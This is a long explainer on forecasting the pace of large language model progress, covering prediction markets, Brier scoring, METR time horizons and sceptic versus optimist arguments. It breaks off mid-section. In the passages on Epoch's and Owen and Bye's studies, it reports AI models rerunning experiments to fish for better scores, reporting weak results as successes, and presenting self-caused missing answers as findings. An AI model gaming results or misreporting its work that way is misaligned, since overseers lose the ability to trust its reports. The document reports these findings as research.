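# Forecasts, bets and prediction markets on the pace of progress in large language models

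## What do forecasts about language models predict, and how are they scored?

Forecasts about large language models are probabilities assigned to future events in AI, such as a company releasing a particular model by a given date, a model reaching a certain score on a test, or the industry earning a certain sum. Some forecasters bet money on their forecasts, while others only record them publicly. Most of the method predates these models. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars argued that prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, could improve public and private decisions. The two leading exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, now handle billions of dollars a month, according to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026). AI accounts for little of this trading. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume is betting on sport,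 and Asterisk found only some dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million bet on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date.

### What people forecast

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a vast body of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. Its makers then train it further to follow instructions and, increasingly, to work as an agent, which means using other software over many steps to finish a task. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. A new release usually means a model that a company opens to outside users under a new name, whether in an app, through a paid programming interface or as a file anyone can download. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of measurements by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gained an entry for GPT-5 in August 2025 and then, by April 2026, entries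 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Without a written rule, people can disagree about whether those last four are new models or revisions of one, and about whether a preview that only chosen customers can use counts as a release.

Release dates are the simplest thing to forecast, since a model is either released by the deadline or not. Kalshi explains its system to newcomers with a hypothetical contract on whether a company will launch a product before the end of the year. But a release date depends as much on a company's plans as on its science, and a model released on time can still perform worse than expected.

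Some forecasts predict whose model will rank first. Kalshi's weekly "Best AIs this week?" contracts settle based on rankings from Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. According to Asterisk, AI experts do not regard these votes as a credible measure. Rank is relative, so a laboratory can lose first place without its model getting worse, and correctly forecasting the leader gives little information about how fast the field is progressing.

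Some forecasts are more directly about the pace of progress, such as what a model will score on a named test by December or whether an AI will prove a named theorem. The most ambitious ones are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, though forecasters differ on the exact definition.

Other forecasts are about effects in the world, such as the revenue of AI companies or the number of employed programmers. These depend on prices, laws and habits as well as on the models. Companies record their revenue, but jobs lost to AI are hard to distinguish in the statistics from jobs lost to high interest rates. A person can consistently expect the next model to arrive on schedule, its scores to jump sharply and employment to show no visible change. Much of the disagreement over whether progress is "fast" comes from people thinking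 of different kinds of outcomes.

### Benchmarks and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. METR's suite, for example, has 228 self-contained problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. The tasks stay fixed only between revisions. METR (2026) produced this set in January by adding 73 tasks to an earlier set of 170, removing 15 and changing another 53.

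A raw score on such a set means little to an outsider, so METR converts it into hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the result as the 50% time horizon: the time that people typically need for tasks which a model completes half the time. To get it, METR first hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or falls back on an expert's estimate where it has no reliable time. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task. Finally it fits a curve to the successes and failures, which in its simplest form is

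P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%; with b = 1, for instance, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures how long the tasks take humans, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended, a misreading common enough that METR addresses it first in its list of questions. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The humans in the comparison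 were new to each task, like a new hire, so an employee who knows the codebase would need less time.

One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), also cautioned that horizons vary widely between kinds of work and that each estimate is imprecise. Horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

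The trend in time horizons is much more certain than any single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, which is a little more than a tripling every year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also need not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

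These details matter for forecasts of the measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. METR's interval for that one model was wider than the range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles for the end of the year.

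The cause was saturation, the point at which the best models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. METR's suite had few very long tasks, and once a model solved most of those, almost any longer horizon fitted the data about as well. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The remedy is to add harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Anyone who forecasts a benchmark score is therefore also assuming that the benchmark will still be able to measure it on the forecast date.

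### Who makes the forecasts

Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade event contracts in dollars. Polymarket does the same with cryptocurrency and records every trade on a public ledger. Customers on both bet against one another rather than against the house, as they would at a casino (Roberts, 2025, *Investors are betting big on 'prediction markets' Kalshi and Polymarket*). Manifold is also a market, but it uses play money and lets users write the questions. Metaculus is a forecasting platform without trading. People enter probabilities, and the site pools them into a community forecast and keeps score.

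Other forecasts come from people chosen to take part. Superforecasters are selected for their unusually accurate records on past questions. The idea grew out of tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran with funding from the US intelligence community. On expert panels, specialists answer the same kind of question at intervals. The main one for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One-off surveys of AI researchers reach more people but record their views at only one point in time.

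A survey median weights all respondents equally and is fixed at the date they answered, while a market price changes by the minute and gives the most weight to the people who bet the most money. They may bet more because they know more, or only because they are more confident.

Every forecasting question or contract needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how it settles. At Kalshi, a staff member applies the rules. At Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes. In the standard cautionary example, which did not involve AI, Polymarket traders staked over $100 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. He appeared in an outfit that some of the press called a suit, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on No.

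### What a price of 60 cents means

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain model comes out by 31 December and nothing otherwise, and "Yes" trades at 60 cents. Whoever takes the other side pays 40 cents for "No", and the winner collects the combined dollar. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* uses the same figures. The implied probability is 60% because a contract with a 60% chance of paying $1 is worth 60 cents on average, so a buyer who believes the chance is 60% expects to break even.

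Now take a buyer who believes the chance is 75%. If the model comes out she gains 40 cents, and if it does not she loses the 60 she paid. By her own estimate the average result is

0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = 15 cents per contract

which is just the gap between her 75 and the market's 60. She should buy, and if enough people share her view their buying pushes the price up towards 75 cents. But even if she is exactly right about the odds, she loses her whole stake one time in four. She need not wait for December, either. If rumours of a delay cut the price to 40 cents she can sell to another trader and lose 20 cents instead of 60.

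The probability implied by a market price is accurate to within a few percentage points at best, and less accurate when hardly anyone trades. When the best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37 cents, although anyone who wants the contract at once must pay 40. Fees add to the imprecision. Kalshi's were around 1% of a bet in 2025, according to Roberts.

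### Scoring a forecast

Traders have their profits as a rough measure of skill. For everyone else the usual yardstick is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Lower is better. Say three people forecast the release of a model, and the model comes out:

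| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | 0.04 |

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, a useful baseline for knowing nothing. (Brier's original version sums over both outcomes and gives scores twice as large, so scores from different sources are not always comparable.) Squaring penalizes confident misses heavily, and it also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the buyer who believes 75% says 75%, she expects a score of 0.1875. If she says 100% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.25.

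Forecasts can also be judged on calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Asterisk tested the calibration of thousands of settled contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. It used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before the end, because prices keep moving until the outcome is known and the choice of day affects the result. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the questions in a set turn out Yes, giving every question a 30% chance achieves this. The Brier score does reflect this failure, at 0.21, but it also depends on how hard the questions were. Asterisk therefore did not rank the real-money exchanges against Manifold and Metaculus, because too few of their questions overlapped.

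A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast gave a probability of 0% or 100%. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the person who said 20% in the table did badly on that question but may still have judged the odds correctly. Similarly, a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile contains 60% of the probability, so a well-calibrated forecaster should see two results in five fall outside it.

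Judging a forecaster takes many questions, and with AI even many may not be enough. If ten unrelated events each had a 20% chance, all ten would happen about once in ten million tries, so seeing all ten happen would be strong evidence that the odds were too low. But ten questions about language models in the same year are related. One better training method can raise every score at once, in which case ten misses are closer to a single miss than to ten separate ones.

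## Why do sceptics expect slower progress, or less from it?

Sceptics about AI progress often disagree about which forecasts to doubt. Some expect the next models to be barely better than the last. Others expect test scores to keep rising but think people will still have to redo much of what the models produce. A third group accepts that the models are useful but still forecasts ordinary economic growth, because companies and laws change slowly. A surprising benchmark result may therefore refute some of these views but not others.

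### Diminishing returns from the methods

In one sense everybody accepts diminishing returns. In pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, researchers measure the model's prediction error as a quantity called loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss L falls as a small power of the computing power C that goes into training, roughly

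L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Forecasters disagree about whether developers can keep paying for these increases, whether a small drop in loss still produces a noticeable gain in ability, and whether other methods can take over if it does not.

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Within days Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a lecture that December he attributed this to developers having only one internet to train on. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the reports as confirmation of his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting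 a Wall*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "there is no wall".

The sceptics seem to have been right about Orion. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and soon announced that it would withdraw the model from its programming interface in favour of a cheaper one. But by then progress was also coming from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In December 2024, about a month after the argument over the wall, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained this way that reasons at length before it answers. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, the best score rose from 2% before o3 to 24% after it, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On a test of real software repairs, the best score rose from 55% to 71.7%.

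The argument returned when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman had likened using it to talking with a PhD-level expert, but many users saw little improvement, and some asked for the previous model back. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Part of the disappointment arose because people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released much of the gain in o3 and other models. METR's time horizons hardly suggest a plateau. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about six months later, was about five times its estimate for GPT-5, though very imprecise.

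Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, objects more to the design of language models than to the returns on scale. He argues that a system trained on text learns too little about the physical world to plan in it, and that researchers should build models that learn from video and other sensory data instead. In lectures since 2023 he has added an argument from arithmetic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, then the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

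(1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The weak point is the assumption that the model cannot recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and an agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. LeCun's point about the physical world does not depend on this arithmetic, and results in mathematics or software are little evidence for or against it.

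Optimists answer the claim of diminishing returns mainly by pointing to recent progress. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time per question, and software that lets a model act as an agent. In October 2026 he judged that all four were still working and that several of his own numbers had been too low (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A month later Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, and METR calculated that even OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling faster since early 2026 than before.

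All this counts heavily against the claim as sceptics made it in 2024 and 2025. They could still be right that reinforcement learning gave a one-off boost and that its gains will run out too, but they should say in advance what would show this. Good evidence for diminishing returns would be a slowdown in scores on fresh, unsaturated tests that lasted a year or more while spending on compute kept rising. If scores instead kept improving at the same pace through 2028, as Todd expects, the claim would be mostly refuted.

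The sceptics' position has been hardest to defend in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new results from an internal model. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or might only be a clever use of proof-checking software that would not work outside fields where a computer can verify the answer. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its procedure and failure rate for outsiders to tell which.

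In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it would not carry over to other fields. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on the proof checker Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics, and medicine has nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which in his view generalized to very little.

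The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), tired of replies of this sort, complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "neverending shell game" in which people insist that they never doubted whatever AI has just done, and name some further feat that really would change their minds. The complaint fits many sceptics better than it fits Marcus, who points to his 2024 prediction that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

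His distinction can also be tested, since it implies that models should improve most where answers are easiest to check. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's capabilities index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. This is weak support, because computers can check much software too and the gap may only reflect what each company chose to train for, so work that computers can't grade provides better evidence.

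### Scores that rise faster than usefulness

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, accepts that benchmark scores are climbing as fast as the optimists predicted. But Epoch AI quotes him as saying that models are getting "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", meaning the people who think AGI is a long way off. His main explanation, in a 2025 essay, is that models do not learn on the job. An employee remembers last week's corrections, while a model largely starts afresh with each task. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, is a similar sceptic. Epoch AI traces much of his disagreement with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, to different views of how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so the two could still agree on the scores themselves.

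A benchmark score could mislead for ordinary reasons. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do, without reference to human performance. Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. The three researchers therefore tested models on their own organization's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

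Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, from October 2026, with work that met 65% of the items on the list Epoch uses to judge its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. At 65%, a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. The items the models met may have been the easy ones, so they are not necessarily two thirds of the way to taking over the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test.

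Epoch ran the test again in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these work tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

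Many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will soon do AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested one part of that assumption. They asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recent one developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the human technique. Each got 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors, the chips that train AI, and no internet access.

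GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers corrected for its method slowing down training and excluded gains that broke the rules. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would raise their scores, and both reported their results as successes. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training did better but still fell short, which suggests that they had trouble implementing an idea as well as coming up with one. This was a single task, and the models might have done better or worse with a different invention.

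Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent open-ended questions instead of a fixed target. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days with access to the open web, paid time on graphics processors and $3,000 of model usage. The original authors then reviewed the agent's two papers as if for the conference. They scored one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

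According to the logs, one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up when the first results were poor, and wrote papers about negative findings. They finished with more than half of their usage budget unused. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats, although the project needed rethinking. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

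The same study is also evidence against a stronger kind of scepticism, which holds that agents will get stuck in errors they cannot resolve. Nine of eleven collaborators expected this before the runs. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and people had to step in for only one technical fault. LeCun's formula predicts that the agents would have gone off track long before the sixth day. Unlike the models in Owen and Bye's test, they did not misrepresent their results. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the questions, which may have made them harsher, but the scores were so low that more lenient reviewers would probably have rejected both papers too. Two papers are a small sample, but the study found the engineering essentially solved, and two of the best-known sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor,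 helped to run it.

The Remote Labor Index provides a longer series of results, based on paid freelance work. It measures the share of real projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, on which an agent's work is as good as a professional's. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent managed 2.5% at the index's launch in October 2025. By mid-2026 the best was still under 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. But the index's makers report in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the newest models automate substantially more of the work than their predecessors.

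Optimists expect jumps like this because usefulness may come in steps. A client cannot use a building plan that is 80% right, so a model can improve for years without being useful and then become good enough for many projects at once. By LeCun's formula, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate of a ten-step job from 35% to 90%. Epoch has already seen such a change on a small scale. Fable 5.1 usually gets a basic chart-making task right in one try, so Hong and colleagues removed it from their test, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Owen and Bye report poor results but call progress "exceptionally fast" and judge that models would have scored far worse a year earlier. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on AI reviewers' verdicts if those reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. But both papers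 in their study were bad, so it could not show whether the reviewers could tell the difference or simply rejected everything.

Some of the gap may also come from how people use the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds that Anthropic's best model is not appreciably better than its lesser one for most everyday purposes, but is better on long or difficult tasks. Someone who mostly uses models to draft emails will therefore notice little progress, however fast the models improve.

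Patel's claim would be harder to defend if agents began to pass tests graded by people about as quickly as they have saturated automatically graded ones. An accepted paper in a larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' experiment would be some evidence of this, and a Remote Labor Index near 50% within a couple of years would be much stronger evidence. The best model's score on Epoch's tasks has already risen from 65% to 82% in a month, but there are too few tasks to rely on that result.

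### Slow change in the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are best known for arguing that people and organizations will adopt AI slowly even if the models are strong. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of applications, and both from the adoption of those applications. Adoption moves at the speed at which institutions change, which took decades for earlier general technologies such as electricity, their main example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the factory floor around many small motors and retrained the workers. When GPT-5 disappointed people, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned readers drawn to their view by the disappointment that they might have misunderstood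 it, since the argument would hold even if GPT-5 had been brilliant.

Jobs add another delay because they combine many tasks. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, writes in *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (One Useful Thing) that his job includes teaching, research, administrative work and annual reports. An AI that does one of these well changes how he spends his day without replacing him.

Software, a field that took up AI early, shows the effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A simple calculation suggests why coding activity can rise so much more than releases. Suppose that writing code is a third of the work of getting a program to its users,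 and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Even if AI made writing the code instant, the same people could finish only 50% more programs unless the other two thirds also sped up. The downloads are a harder problem for optimists, because they suggest that some of the extra software found few users.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for so large a boom because most of the money goes on imports. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures measure spending on AI and the wealth it has created for shareholders, but not gains in productivity from using it. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". AI's mathematical results in 2026 have not changed this. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson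 (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in those 372 papers would find some.

Optimists point first to revenue. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold during 2025, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. Epoch AI treats this as a counterpoint to Patel, since customers seldom pay for something useless. Todd adds that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July 2026. That is about a third of 1% of an economy of some $30 trillion, so it is consistent with Furman's figures. Todd had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now and agrees that there has been none, but the two sides differ over how long that will last.

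The optimists' other reply is that the most important user of AI may be the company that makes it. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research the same day, without waiting for regulators or for other industries to reorganize. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that coding agents were already speeding up its research, though unevenly. If faster research leads to better models, capabilities could advance a long way while the rest of the economy changes little. Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett disputed this in a 2025 essay. They argued that research involves a great deal besides abstract reasoning, so by the time AI can do all of it, AI will probably be doing much of the economy's other work as well.

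Slow adoption is the hardest of the sceptics' claims to refute quickly, because it implies that nothing dramatic will show up in the statistics for years, and so far nothing has. But it can be tested. If adoption is slow, software releases and downloads should keep lagging behind the volume of code, and productivity growth outside the technology industry should stay near its usual rate even after models can do most of the tasks in an occupation. Several years of much faster productivity growth across ordinary firms would be strong evidence that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. A further rise in spending on data centres would not be, because it would not show that anyone needs what they produce.

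## Why do optimists expect fast progress to continue?

Optimists point to measurements that have risen steadily for years, some of them faster since 2024. They also argue that the methods behind the rise still work, and that when one stalls, another can take over. In addition, AI now does a growing share of AI research. If this makes each new model arrive sooner, progress could become faster than past trends imply. This is the most contested part of the optimists' argument, and someone can doubt it and still expect the trends to continue.

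### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's time horizon is easy to extend into the future because it has grown roughly exponentially. If the longest horizon is h0 now and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

Suppose that on 20 April 2026 the best model's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, was 1.5 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours, by the end of the year, about 8.4 months later. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 6.4 hours. Todd writes that the 80% horizon had already reached 3 hours in April. Starting from 3 hours would double both results, which is about as much difference as the faster doubling rate makes.

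| Doubling time | Growth in a year | End of 2026, from 1.5 hours | End of 2026, from 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 3.4 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 6.4 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 7.5 hours | 15.1 hours |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 10.9 hours | 21.9 hours |

All these rates are close to METR's estimates of growth in the 50% horizon over different periods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of its task set, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months in the November update. He adds that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.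 If that is a 50% horizon, it is more than three times METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

Forecasters could extend other curves instead of an exponential, and METR has tested some of them. For models released from early 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date. METR also considered a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, but rejected it because growth showed no sign of slowing. It warned, however, that small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings, so the data could not have revealed a plateau that was still a year or two away.

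### How solid is the faster trend?

The table shows that a forecast depends heavily on which past years it extends. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, began growing roughly twice as fast around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. On this index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 the following March, a rate of about 15 points a year. The faster trend continued, but Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would last, so his own forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new rates.

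Part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The estimated horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis otherwise supports the trend, notes that stronger experts may have tended to attempt the harder tasks, which could be checked only with METR's unpublished data. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and true growth was faster than the chart suggests.

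A subtler problem comes from Fithian's finding that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in February 2025, so much of the growth between them could have required little improvement in the models. If so, growth should have slowed once models passed that range. But Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised tasks in November 2025, a doubling every 3.7 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with nearly six months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of these rates is based on two noisy estimates, but they suggest that growth sped up.

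A more general worry is that people choose benchmarks because models are improving on them. A test on which scores don't improve for two years attracts little attention. Scores on well-known benchmarks will therefore tend to rise faster than general ability. Progress on two benchmarks can also accelerate at the same time simply because they contain the same kind of task.

Epoch AI's own analysis provides some evidence for this worry. One of its four measures, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. In METR's November update, too, models did much worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful.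 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Optimists can answer that WeirdML scores kept rising at their old pace, so even the least favourable of Epoch's measures shows steady progress. METR also found that other kinds of work show exponential trends similar to the one for software, though from different starting levels. The evidence for acceleration is strong on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but on other tasks the evidence is better for continued improvement than for acceleration.

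### Four methods that still work

An extrapolation is more convincing if the causes of past growth are still present, and Todd judges that his four sources of progress are. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes how these sources fit together. Pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model use it.

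Developers improve pretraining with more computing power, better-chosen text and more efficient training methods. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can grade the attempts. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) illustrates the effect of reinforcement learning with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

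A model can use more computing power at answer time by reasoning for longer on each question, and it often does better when its user pays for the extra computing.

Agent scaffolding is the software that connects a model to tools, passes it the results and keeps track of the task. When METR ran its old tasks under two different set-ups, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes in one and 6.0 minutes in the other. Most models were less sensitive to the set-up, and better scaffolding alone could not explain an increase in time horizons from minutes to days.

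Epoch cautions that three changes happened within the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and models got more computing power at answer time. Their separate effects are therefore hard to measure. This matters for forecasts because, if most of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning, it may depend on a single method that could reach its limits. If several changes contributed, a problem with one would slow progress less.

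### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Laboratories rarely release such data, which bear directly on the sceptics' 2024 claim that pretraining had levelled off.

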